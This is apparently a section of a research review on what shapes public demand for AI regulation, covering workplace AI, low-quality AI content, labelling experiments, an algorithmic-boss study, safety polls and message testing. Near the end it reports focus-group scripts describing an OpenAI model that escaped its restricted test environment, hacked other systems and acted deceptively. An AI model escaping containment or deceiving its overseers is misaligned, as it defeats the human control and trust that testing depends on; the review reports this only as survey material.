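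A difference between the groups still wouldn't prove that compulsion caused it, because employers don't impose AI at random. A bank that requires AI probably employs more graduates than a restaurant that doesn't, and in the King's College London figures, graduates worry more about being replaced. Some workers under a requirement would have used AI anyway, and some who hated it may have found another job. Researchers could test the effect better by following a large company that introduces a requirement in some offices several months before others. They could then compare how much employees' views changed in the early offices and in those still waiting, provided the company didn't start with the offices where staff were keenest on AI.

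The effect of compulsion might also depend on how employers introduce AI. Gallup found that, in organisations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports their team's use of it are about seven times as likely as others to strongly agree that it gives them more chances to do what they do best. This may be because employees who already like AI see their managers as more supportive. But if the link is even partly causal, a clerk with training and a supportive manager could come to like a tool she didn't ask for.

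Being managed by software has clearer links to unhappiness at work. Eurofound found that employees whose work is scheduled, allocated or monitored by software report higher demands and more strain than others, and that performance monitoring has the strongest links to poor health and well-being. These are associations, and companies may introduce such software where work is already hectic. The findings also cover working conditions, not opinions on AI, so they can't show whether strained employees want new laws.

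Workers who resent AI at work may blame their employer rather than the technology, and turn to a union rather than lawmakers. In the AFL-CIO poll, 38% of voters rated unions positively on dealing with AI's threat to jobs, compared with 17% for the Democrats, 10% for the Republicans and 6% for employers. A union federation sponsored the poll, so the ranking deserves some caution. But unions can win protections through bargaining, without a new law. In May 2026, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA reached a tentative agreement under which film studios would use AI-generated characters only if they "bring unique value to a production". Actors with that protection may feel less need for a law on AI in film, but their contract would not require AI developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

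## Does seeing low-quality AI content increase demand for regulation?

Nobody has yet shown that seeing low-quality AI content makes people want AI regulated, though some commentators argue that it does. The closest good evidence is an American experiment in which reading about politicians using AI to deceive voters raised support for halting AI development by nine percentage points. But reading a warning about fake campaign videos is very different from seeing low-quality AI content in a feed. Most other experiments on AI content measure whether people trust it, not whether they want the government to regulate it.

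### What counts as AI slop?

"AI slop" has no agreed definition, according to *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026), a report on a meeting of 20 experts that Columbia University held in March 2026. The report uses the term for content that people generate quickly and in bulk to attract engagement. One famous example is "Shrimp Jesus", a series of AI images that merged Jesus with shrimp and spread across Facebook in 2024.

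Participants at the meeting sketched a "Slop Funnel", which sorts AI-made content by how much harm it does and whether anyone intends it. The funnel starts with creative or useful content, such as a competent summary of a long document. Slop comes next, cluttering feeds and taking up attention but often doing no obvious damage. Election misinformation follows, and scams and sexual images of people who never consented are at the far end. A deepfake designed to swing an election is arguably not slop, because its maker wants people to believe something false.

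In practice, the categories overlap. Many of the Shrimp Jesus posts came from spam networks that later sent users to scam websites or pages full of adverts.

Ordinary users draw similar distinctions. In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) analysed 516 posts and comments that mentioned "AI slop" in six Reddit forums between January 2023 and October 2025. People complained about merged bodies, misspelt signs, nonsensical plots and videos of cruelty to animals. Some defended good AI content as different from slop. The sample covers only people who already use the word "slop", some in forums devoted to mocking it, so it leaves out anyone who enjoys such videos or never wonders where they came from.

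### How much slop do people see, and why do others make it?

There is no reliable estimate of how much slop a typical person sees, mainly because platforms don't share the data. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to track public posts on Facebook.

The available figures mostly measure how much AI content is published, which is a poor guide to how much people encounter because some of it may have no audience. Li and Banks note that Spotify removed 75 million "spammy" AI-generated tracks. Weedon and colleagues describe a children's YouTube channel that released up to 50 new videos in a day, and a journalist's list of more than 8,300 AI-generated fake news sites in French. Some early research suggests that AI content is less dominant in certain sectors than public debate implies.

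People make slop because it costs almost nothing to produce and platforms share advertising revenue with creators who attract attention. Advertisers reportedly pay about $1 per thousand YouTube views in Pakistan but $5 to $7 in the United States, so creators in poorer countries have a reason to aim at Western audiences.

Weedon and colleagues describe a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso who used his phone in December 2025 to make a fake news report of a coup in France. He had previously tried videos of a man turning into a snake and of whales falling from the sky. The coup video drew over 12 million views on Facebook and earned him about €7. He apparently had little interest in French politics, but had found that a fake coup attracted more attention than the whales. He then advertised lessons in making AI videos for about €10 an hour.

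Some people evidently like this material. Li and Banks describe a one-minute AI video, viewed 186.5 million times, about a cat who leaves her partner for a richer one. Demand seems weaker when AI video is offered on its own. OpenAI's Sora app, which offered little else, peaked at around a million users and fell below 500,000 before the company announced in March 2026 that it would close the app.

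### Could slop be driving the backlash against AI?

The journalist Brian Merchant has argued that slop directly fuels the backlash against AI. Weedon and colleagues cite this argument and add that most people have encountered generative AI mainly through feeds full of slop. This second claim is doubtful in the United States, where most adults in the Rutgers survey had used AI tools. The Columbia report itself says that researchers have done too little to measure the effects on people who know AI mainly through slop.

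For slop to increase demand for regulation in the way Merchant's argument suggests, a person has to notice that AI made the content. She then has to trust its source, or online content in general, less than before. She has to blame AI or the platform rather than whoever posted it. Finally, she has to respond by wanting the state to act, rather than by scrolling past. Even if three-quarters of the people who reached each step completed it, fewer than a third would complete all four.

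People might also want regulation because slop irritates them, even if it doesn't make them trust anything less, or because they have read news reports about it. But noticing, distrust and blame are the steps on which there is some evidence.

Competent AI writing is harder to notice than crude slop. In the survey *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), people read news articles by humans and by AI and generally found the AI articles just as trustworthy. If AI tools keep improving, people could see more AI content but notice less of it.

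People can also suspect AI where there is none. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines reviews on Amazon, where buyers have no sure way to check who wrote a book and any title can attract suspicion. It cites earlier research finding that people trust AI writing less mainly when they believe they are looking at a mixture of human and AI work. Social media feeds are such a mixture, so the amount of slop people think they see could rise even if the real amount did not.

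### Does knowing that AI made something reduce trust?

Seeing low-quality AI content usually increases demand for regulation, but the loss of trust tends to be limited to the content itself. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust, whether or not participants already suspected it. It also describes a study in which 565 people rated paintings as less beautiful and meaningful when they believed AI had made them.

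The best test of whether distrust spreads further comes from Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*. In mid-2024 they showed an article about universal basic income, designed to look like a BBC News page, to 3,861 British adults from a panel that recruits at randomly chosen addresses. For about half of them, chosen at random, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report. Some people read a version that only praised basic income, and others read a balanced one. The table shows how the label changed people's answers.

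| Question | Scale | Effect of the AI label | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How accurate is the information? | 5 points | −0.16 | Yes |
| How interested are you in learning more about basic income? | 4 points | −0.10 | Yes |
| How likely are you to support basic income? | 5 points | −0.02 | No |
| How concerned are you about misinformation in online news? | 5 points | −0.01 | No |

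People thought the labelled article was slightly less accurate, but they did not become more worried about misinformation in general. The sample was large enough to make this result meaningful, and judging by the published statistics, the label is unlikely to have raised general worry by more than about 0.07 points. The label's effect on perceived accuracy did not clearly differ between one-sided and balanced articles.

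Familiarity with AI reduced the label's effect. About half the participants read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI before the article, and for them the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points, compared with roughly 0.24 points for the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal. The British public has heard much more about AI since then, so the same label might now have even less effect. But someone who got to know AI through slop could react more strongly to the label than someone who read a neutral paragraph.

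An American experiment found even less effect. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 people an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages shifted people's views of the policies by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Although 92% of the participants who received a label believed it, the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds, how accurate they found the message or whether they meant to share it.

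The two experiments had different results for perceived accuracy. One possible reason is that Gallegos and colleagues described the AI as an expert, while the British label named ChatGPT, which some participants may have distrusted in particular. The American experiment also had only a little over 500 people in each group, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the British one. In both experiments, knowing that AI wrote a text did not clearly change its influence on policy views.

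Neither experiment provides much evidence about the effects of slop. Both showed people a competent text once, whereas slop is bad and people may see it every day. Readers learned from the labels where a text came from, but they didn't see how poor AI's work can be, as they would in a video of a cat with human fingers. Labels did not change support for the policies tested, but these were basic income and matters such as college sport, so the finding is no evidence about support for AI rules.

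In a few experiments that showed people actual deepfakes, the damage was also largely limited to the politicians depicted. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found in an experiment with 2,085 participants that fake scandal videos damaged an innocent politician's reputation, whether they were made with AI or older editing techniques. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which some participants saw a fake video twice. Among Americans, the second viewing further damaged the politician's reputation, but the videos did not change their wider political beliefs. These studies measured views of politicians and politics, not demand for AI regulation.

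### Whom do people blame?

People who dislike slop often seem to blame the platforms that spread it. One of the four main themes that Li and Banks identified on Reddit was the overreach of recommendation algorithms, which choose what appears in a feed. This fits how the platforms work, since users who pause on a strange video may soon be shown more like it.

Many responses to slop have bypassed governments. In an open letter to the heads of YouTube and Google in April 2026, more than 200 child advocacy groups and experts demanded that YouTube bar slop from its app for children. The volunteers who run Reddit's forums have often banned slop themselves. If a platform reduces slop in response to such pressure, some people may lose interest in a law. Those who still want one may want it to regulate recommendation algorithms or payments to creators rather than AI developers.

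People seem more willing to blame the technology when the content is deceptive. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports a US experiment from June 2024 that randomly assigned 1,985 people to four groups. One group read about campaigns using AI to deceive voters, another about using it to reach voters, and a third about using it to run internal operations. The fourth read nothing. Among those who read about deception, 38% wanted to halt AI development, compared with 29% of those who read nothing. Allowing for sampling error, the true effect is probably between 3 and 15 points.

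The question proposed a drastic measure. In an earlier version of Jungherr and colleagues' article, the wording was that powerful AI "should be stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". People who had read about deception were also more inclined to put safety before innovation and to want stricter oversight of AI in elections.

The follow-up experiment, with 4,451 people, used texts that attributed the deception to one of the two main parties. Participants did not rate that party any lower, even when they saw its behaviour as a violation of campaign norms. Democrats nevertheless became more supportive of halting AI development. Blaming AI may be easier than blaming one's own party, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Democrats reacted the same way when the deception was attributed to Republicans.

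Slop would probably have a weaker effect than this. In a separate survey of 1,199 Americans, Jungherr and colleagues found that people objected more to deceptive uses of AI than to other campaign uses, and most slop is silly rather than deceptive. Participants in the experiments read descriptions of what campaigns do, so the result, like those from the experiments with news articles, shows the effect of information rather than of seeing the content itself. The researchers point out that short texts may understate the effect of repeated, emotionally charged videos.

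### Experiments that come closer to a direct test

A direct test would show AI-made content to randomly chosen people and then ask them about regulation. Ringdahl's undergraduate thesis, *Deepfakes and Democracy* (2025), roughly followed this design with 104 participants. They saw real or AI-manipulated media and gave their views on two Californian bills, SB 1047 on the safety of the largest AI models and SB 942 on disclosure of AI content. Participants strongly supported robust regulation but were moderately sceptical that labels would help.

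The idea is good, but the sample is far too small to settle the question. With two equal groups, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in support only if the difference were at least about 27 percentage points. A study of that size would usually fail to detect the nine-point effect of reading about deception.

*AI-Generated Political Information and Democracy* (Biddle, Chernykh and Sanhueza Petrarca, 2025) is a December 2025 plan for a larger Australian experiment and contains no results. About 3,500 people would read about an imaginary election. Depending on the version, AI-generated false information would dominate online content about the election, make up a moderate amount of it, or hardly appear. Participants would then answer questions about trust, democracy and regulation. The experiment would test the effect of reading that such content is common, not of seeing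 it.

The same Australian survey includes questions about how much of the political content people saw during the 2025 federal election they believe was AI-generated, and whether Australia should regulate AI more strictly. The answers could show whether people who think they saw more AI content are more likely to want stricter rules. But people who already distrust AI may be quicker to conclude that a post is AI-generated, so a link would not prove that seeing the content increased their support for regulation.

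In *Support for deepfake regulation*, Swiss researchers Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025) found no link between how often people saw deepfakes and how much they supported regulating them. In September 2023, they asked 1,361 people how often they came across deepfakes on social media, messaging apps and video platforms, and whether they wanted deepfakes banned or regulated. After adjustment for other factors, each extra point of exposure on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.01 points more support (interval −0.04 to +0.06). Even at the top of that interval, people who "often" saw deepfakes would score only about a third of a point higher than people who "never" did.

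One of those adjustments, holding perceived risk constant, could have hidden an effect. If seeing deepfakes makes people more worried and that worry makes them want rules, the estimate for exposure would leave out this effect. But separate analyses found no clear link between exposure and perceived risk to politics, the media or the economy. The study is still limited because people can report only the deepfakes they noticed.

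Perceived risk, especially to the media and the economy, predicted support for regulation much better. Respondents also thought that deepfakes influenced other people's opinions more than their own, and those who saw a larger influence on others were slightly more supportive of regulation. Someone who recognizes an AI image as fake may still want a law because she worries that her grandfather will believe it. This resembles the sociotropic concern, or concern for society rather than oneself, that may explain other support for AI rules.

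### Surveys on disclosure

*Australians demand AI labelling as trust concerns grow* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey of nearly 10,000 consumers in seven markets by the polling firm YouGov and Meltwater, which sells media monitoring to marketing and public relations teams. In Australia, 89% wanted stronger government regulation of the use and disclosure of AI-generated content, and 86% wanted brands to label it. While 64% thought they could identify AI-generated content, 88% worried about being unable to tell what was real.

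Meltwater has a commercial interest in the subject, since its customers need advice on how to use AI without losing the public's trust. The regulation question also covers both the use of AI and its disclosure and, as reported, mentions no cost. While 29% of Australians would trust a brand less for using AI-generated content, 22% would trust it more, which suggests that many people who want labels don't object to the content itself.

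Readers of AI-assisted news also tend to want disclosure, even though it can make them more suspicious. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod and Cools, 2026), an experiment with 40 participants, found that about two-thirds preferred a detailed account of how AI had contributed to an article, and that only some kinds of disclosure lowered trust.

American polls show similar support for protections against deepfakes. In Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025), 84% of respondents agreed that people need protection from unauthorised use of their voice and likeness. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports overwhelming support among both Republicans and Democrats for two proposed rules on deepfakes. Rules on labels and deepfakes may or may not count as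 safety regulation.

Support is so broad that seeing slop can make little difference to whether people want stronger regulation. If half of Australians saw a lot of slop and half saw little, and all of the 11% who did not ask for stronger regulation were in the second half, 78% of that half would still want it. Seeing slop could still make people feel more strongly about rules they already favour, but these surveys did not measure that.

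People can also worry about AI content without having seen it. In *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a survey of 1,403 British adults, about 90% were concerned about deepfakes, but on average only 15% reported having seen harmful ones. Most of that concern must have come from other sources, such as the news, other people or a general distrust of what appears online.

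## Which moves opinion more, personal experience or information?

Information changed people's views more than personal experience did in an American field experiment that randomised both. Reading expert comments about AI changed how much workers wanted the government to use algorithms in its decisions, but having an algorithm as a boss did not. The experiment did not measure views on regulating AI developers. In Britain, using ChatGPT changed people's views on limiting AI, so information does not always have the stronger effect.

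### An algorithm as the boss

King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes the experiment. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv began it in February 2023 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid jobs. They invited 2,375 American workers, and 1,502 completed the last of three surveys.

Workers in the first survey generally opposed replacing human officials with predictive algorithms in decisions such as where to send police patrols, whom to parole and who should get food stamps. They were especially opposed when the decisions involved punishment.

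Margalit and Raviv then offered the workers one of two eight-minute tasks. Cataloguing short texts paid $1, while rating comments paid $3 and supposedly suited people who are good at seeing the bigger picture. Three days later, workers who followed the link learned which task they had got and who had decided. Some read that an algorithm had judged their suitability, while others read that a staff member named Danielle or Daniel had. In fact, the researchers assigned everything at random and gave everyone the same work.

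That work was the second half of the experiment. Each worker rated the tone of eight comments. Some workers read experts' predictions about AI, and others read predictions about fashion. Seven of each worker's eight comments leaned the same way. In a hopeful comment about AI, an expert suggested that it might judge more consistently than tired or emotional people. In a gloomy one, an expert warned that a system could discriminate by race even without racial data. Workers also chose the most persuasive comment and explained their choice. Four to seven days later, they answered the questions about government again, in what looked like an unrelated survey from another employer.

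Workers did notice whether their boss was an algorithm or a human. Of those with the algorithmic boss, 73% later recalled that an algorithm had assigned their task, compared with 10% of those with a human boss. Workers with the algorithmic boss were also less satisfied with the assignment and put less effort into the work.

Their views on government use of algorithms stayed the same. The estimated effect of an algorithmic boss ranged from 0.001 to 0.010 on an index of support, and the published statistics make a true effect above about 0.025 unlikely. Whether the algorithm had given them the better or the worse task made no difference. There was also no effect immediately after the work, so the final survey had not missed an early change of opinion that later faded.

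### What the comments changed

Workers who read the positive comments about AI scored 0.043 to 0.045 points higher on the same index than those who read about fashion. The index probably runs from 0 to 1, because the published margins of error are too small for one measured in standard deviations. If so, the comments moved opinion by about four points on a 100-point scale.

Some individual questions showed larger changes. For example, support for letting algorithms decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building was 12 percentage points higher among people who had read positive comments than among those who had read about fashion, and 8 points lower among those who had read negative comments. Views on parole and restraining orders, where opposition was strongest, hardly changed.

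Positive comments had the stronger effect overall. In the experiments with news articles, by contrast, warnings raised support for regulation and good news had no clear effect. The difference may come from the questions. Support for regulation was already high in those experiments, whereas most of these workers opposed government by algorithm, which left more room for good news to have an effect.

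People's opinions also shifted against their initial leanings. Workers who began as sceptics became more favourable to AI after reading positive comments, and those who began with a better opinion of it became less favourable after reading negative ones. Negative comments had little effect on sceptics, who may have already known the arguments. Each set of comments included one with the opposite tone, which workers could have used to support their existing views, but on average their opinions shifted towards the tone of the majority.

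A general change of mood does not explain the results. Cheerful predictions about fashion had no effect on views on AI, and the comments about AI had no effect on views on background checks for gun buyers or quotas for women on company boards.

The final survey came a week later, which makes this better evidence than the framing experiments that measured opinion in the same sitting, though a week is still short. King's College London overstates the gap by describing it as "weeks later". The information was also closer to a one-sided briefing than to the objective information King's describes, because the expert predictions were chosen so that seven out of eight agreed. The timing probably made the information more effective, since only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT in February 2023, and most people would learn less from the same eight comments today.

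### Why did the algorithmic boss make no difference?

The workers learned very little about AI from this brief experience. They read in a message that an algorithm had made a decision worth $2 to them, but they never saw the algorithm work and could not check whether it had judged them well. People who spend half an hour using ChatGPT can see what it does, which may be why that experience did change opinions. A packer whose scheduling software has given him the worst shifts for a year has also learned much more than these workers did.

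The workers' complaints suggest another explanation. Just over a third of the workers commented on the decision, and most of those who did had been refused the better task. Some objected that an algorithm could not know them personally, and others said much the same about Danielle. If people resent being misjudged by humans and algorithms alike, a bad experience with an algorithm gives them little reason to prefer a human official.

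Workers may also have seen no connection between a small job and government policy, as Mutz's account of "morselized" experience predicts. Or they may have seen the connection but judged the policy by its effects on society, giving little weight to their own case. They may also have drawn only a narrow lesson. Being turned down by a hiring algorithm might change someone's view of hiring algorithms, but none of the survey's questions about government concerned hiring.

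Other experiments also find narrow effects. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, put 680 Americans into online discussion groups of five and gave some groups AI tools. People given a chat assistant became more comfortable with AI on social media, the setting where they had just used it. Their comfort rose by about 0.4 points more on a five-point scale than that of people with no AI, even though they rated one another's comments as less informative and lower in quality. Schmidt and colleagues likewise found that a short conversation changed feelings about the chatbot much more than feelings about AI in general.

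The experiment measured support for using AI in government decisions rather than for regulating AI, which also limits what it shows about safety regulation. Someone can want officials to use algorithms to plan street lighting and still want developers to test their most powerful models. A Columbia Data Science Institute profile of Raviv says first-hand experience has limited impact on attitudes towards "AI policy", and suggests that trusted information could help build coalitions for regulation. That may be right, but it goes further than the experiment's findings.

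### Reading about AI and talking with it

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two German experiments, both run in August 2025, that seem to offer another comparison between information and experience. In the first, 862 people read an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors had. In the second, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages, then talked with a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces.

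In both experiments, some people read a version of the article that stressed progress and others a version that stressed risk. The researchers also varied whether the AI seemed human or mechanical. In the first experiment, the article's wording made the AI seem human, mechanical, or neither. In the second, the chatbot was either Kai, a warm character with a human picture, or InfoBot, a terse one with a picture of a chip.

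Silva Luna and colleagues conclude that the hopeful article directly raised trust among people who only read it, but not among those who then talked with a chatbot. The table shows the effect of the hopeful version on trust, compared with the worrying one, on a seven-point scale.

| What people did | How the AI appeared | Effect of hopeful article on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Neither human nor mechanical | +0.43 |
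| Read only | Human-like | +0.03 |
| Read only | Machine-like | −0.05 |
| Read, then talked | Human-like (Kai) | +0.07 |
| Read, then talked | Machine-like (InfoBot) | +0.11 |

The hopeful article clearly raised trust only when its wording made the AI seem neither human nor mechanical, and the second experiment had no equivalent version. Averaged across versions, the effect was about 0.14 points for people who only read and 0.09 for people who also talked with the chatbot. This difference is too small to provide much evidence that conversation weakens the influence of what people have read.

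The experiments also can't show how talking with a chatbot affects trust. Everyone in the second experiment talked with one, so no group only read the article. Silva Luna and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two experiments doesn't solve this, because they used different articles and subjects. The researchers also removed people who never sent the chatbot a message, so the second sample includes only people willing to talk with it.

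In the second experiment, the kind of conversation affected how close people felt to the AI. They felt closer to Kai than to InfoBot by about half a point on the seven-point scale, but they did not clearly trust Kai more or find it more useful. None of the questions were about regulation.

### When the experience is about the policy

Experience may affect policy views more when people can see how a policy would change their own lives. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with imagined experience in *The As-If Machine*, using subjects other than AI policy. Their program asks people about their circumstances, begins a story in which an event disrupts their life, and suggests phrases as they continue the story.

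In one experiment, Americans spent about six minutes using a program to write about having to wait 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In another, people wrote about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their daily routine. Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read an expert-written story on the same broad subject, and the other used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

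Compared with reading experts' stories, writing about their own lives raised participants' support for science funding by a modest 0.16 standard deviations and their support for protecting satellites by a substantial 0.54. Judging by the published figures, reading the experts' stories changed attitudes very little compared with writing about something unrelated.

The stories differed in subject matter as well as in whose life they described. The reading group in the science experiment read about a girl whose cancer a new treatment had cured, which is a different argument for funding from a long wait for a specialist. The larger effect of writing could therefore come partly from its subject matter. Compared with reading, writing raised support for science funding by 0.32 standard deviations among people who knew little about the subject and had almost no effect on the rest.

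This exercise combines information with something like experience, since participants learned about a danger by picturing it in their own lives. A clerk might react similarly if she read about an AI-assisted attack on a bank and pictured her own salary not arriving.

### Can the channels be ranked?

These experiments do not show whether experience or information generally moves opinion more. Margalit and Raviv compared one kind of encounter at work with one kind of reading, and did not test voluntary use of AI or exposure to low-quality AI content. The amounts of experience and information were also hard to equate. Workers got one message about an algorithmic boss, but they read eight comments, judged each one and wrote about the most persuasive. An experiment with a month of algorithmic management and a single headline might have had the opposite result.

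Whether experience or information has more effect also depends on what researchers measure. Having an algorithmic boss changed how people worked but not their opinions. Haslberger and colleagues cite research by Ciani, Freget and Manfredi suggesting that information often fails to change behaviour where real exposure to technology does. Personal experience could therefore have more effect on whether someone avoids a tool or leaves a job, while information could have more effect on the policy views they report in polls.

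*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, lists an index of support for AI-specific regulation among its main outcomes. But it varies the videos and information people receive, so it can't compare their effects with those of using AI or working under it.

Directly comparing the effects of personal experience and information would need a very large sample. If using a chatbot lowered support for limits on AI by eight percentage points and reading a favourable article lowered it by four, researchers would need about 2,350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result would still describe only a single encounter of each kind, whereas a warehouse worker may deal with scheduling software every day and read about AI once a month.

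## Do these encounters build support for safety rules or for other rules?

Most Americans support safety rules for advanced AI, but few can have reached that view through personal experience, because almost nobody knowingly encounters a dangerous model. Everyday encounters with AI give people reasons to support other rules, such as job protections, labels on fake videos or bans on local data centres. Labelling videos doesn't prevent the theft of a dangerous model, and blocking a data centre doesn't require anyone to test the systems that would have run there.

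### Which rules would each channel favour?

If people want protection from the harms they notice, the rules they want should depend on how they meet AI.

| How people meet AI | Harms they may notice | Rules they might want |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing to use a chatbot | Mistakes, loss of privacy | Accuracy and data protection |
| Required use or management by software | Surveillance, unfair decisions, lost jobs | Worker protections, human review |
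| AI slop | Fakes, cluttered feeds | Labels, duties on platforms |
| News about AI | Whatever the story covers | Anything from a robot tax to safety testing |
| A data centre nearby | Power bills, noise, water use | Limits on construction |

A data centre may be the most visible sign of AI in a town, although living near the building is not an encounter with AI in the usual sense. People regularly hear about stolen models or AI-designed weapons only from the news, so those who know AI mainly from their own use, their job or their feeds might care less about safety testing than about other rules.

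Pollsters rarely ask about encounters with AI and support for specific rules in the same survey, so there are few direct tests of whether one affects the other. The seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg is an indirect test, because respondents judged proposals for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare separately. Far more people have encountered AI at work than on a battlefield, so if experience mattered most, answers about the workplace should differ from the others. Yet respondents preferred safety to innovation about equally in all three areas. Their views on who should make the rules varied more. They preferred government to technology companies for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for the workplace, where they are most likely to have encountered AI.

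People who use AI are also almost as likely as non-users to oppose new data centres in their area. In the summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 64% of non-users opposed them, as did 60% of both light and heavy users. Heavy users may not connect their chatbot with the buildings that run it, or they may want those buildings somewhere else.

### How many people support specific safety measures?

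In September 2026, 86% of American adults supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Many respondents probably saw slower development as a benefit. When asked about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The 86% therefore doesn't show how many people would accept standards with effects they disliked, such as higher prices.

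People rate safety about as highly as protection for workers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research institute. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. If people mostly wanted rules against harms they had encountered, protecting workers should have rated well above human control. But respondents could call both goals important, so their answers don't show which they would put first.

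Much of the support for safety rules may come from fear of what people will do with AI. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports an October survey in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for many jobs disappearing and 33% for human extinction. Security is a central concern of safety regulation, so people can worry about some of the dangers it covers without believing that AI will cause human extinction.

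### Agreeing with a proposal and choosing between two

Respondents asked about proposals one at a time can agree with all of them without giving anything up. A forced choice between two policies shows which one respondents prefer, but the result depends heavily on the alternative offered.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports answers to both kinds of question from a June online survey of 1,007 likely voters. The institute calls its research independent, but it also advocates regulating advanced AI, and its staff chose the answer options. The table shows the main forced choices.

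| Policy A | Policy B | Chose A (%) | Chose B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78 | 8 |
| Mandatory safety and security standards | Ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66 | 21 |
| Ban on systems more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63 | 17 |
| Required review | Voluntary review | 65 | 22 |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62 | 24 |

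Support for a ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. When the institute asked voters whether they agreed with a single statement, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. That statement is different from the ban, but the contrast suggests that many people who agree with a strict principle would accept milder rules.

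The wording also favoured mandatory standards. The description of the standards mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, while the option of no regulation left all responsibility with users, which few people would choose given those risks. The comparison between mandatory standards and a ban is more informative, because both options were described as protecting people from dangerous systems.

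Support ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions on federal oversight. It was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, one of the more concrete safety measures. By comparison, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems need a guaranteed off switch.

In these choices, voters preferred standards to both no rules and a ban on stronger models. The institute did not ask them to choose between a safety law and a law protecting jobs, so the choices don't show which they would prefer.

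### Which messages win support for safeguards?

Campaigners have tested which messages about AI harms motivate people most, and messages about extinction came last in two studies. The tests did not measure support for particular rules.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a study by the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, those about weapons did moderately well, and those about existential risk did worst.

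The researchers say openly that they want to mobilise the public, and they argue that worry about everyday harms can create demand for broader rules. The result supports the strategy they recommend. Respondents chose among messages the researchers had written, and a single message could distort the score for its theme. One message about AI as a therapist lowered the score for the whole mental health theme. Three differently worded warnings about extinction might have scored better.

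The method ranks themes, so one had to come last even if every message was persuasive. A message that persuades someone to sign a petition about jobs may also do nothing to build support for safety testing. Safety rules often aim to prevent the development of weapons, and that theme ranked near the middle, which suggests that people respond to some catastrophic risks more than to others.

A British trial produced a different order. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on an effective altruism forum, reports that Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index of that willingness, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that only 14% of readers would act. Over a quarter of participants signed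 a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

Social Change Lab also studies persuasion for a purpose. It titled a funding proposal for message experiments *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Its environmental result does not contradict the Seismic Foundation's American ranking, which did not test an environmental theme. But the jobs theme did much less well in Britain, so a campaign that works in one country may not work in the other.

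Warnings of catastrophe can still persuade people who hear a full argument. At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, the audience's median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%, though these people had chosen to attend.

A concrete incident may make warnings about AI more believable. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservatives and liberals reacted as they listened to scripts about AI. In July, warnings from the heads of AI companies persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August, the researchers replaced those warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its restricted test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and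 many were horrified.

Engagious wanted to find a persuasive case for safeguards, and expected that it would have to begin with current harms. It recommends a script that moves from jobs, children and data centres to the incident, then to catastrophe and finally to regulation. It did not publish figures or name its client. The researchers also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole improvement. They did not report testing the same script in a different order, which would show whether starting with current harms helps.

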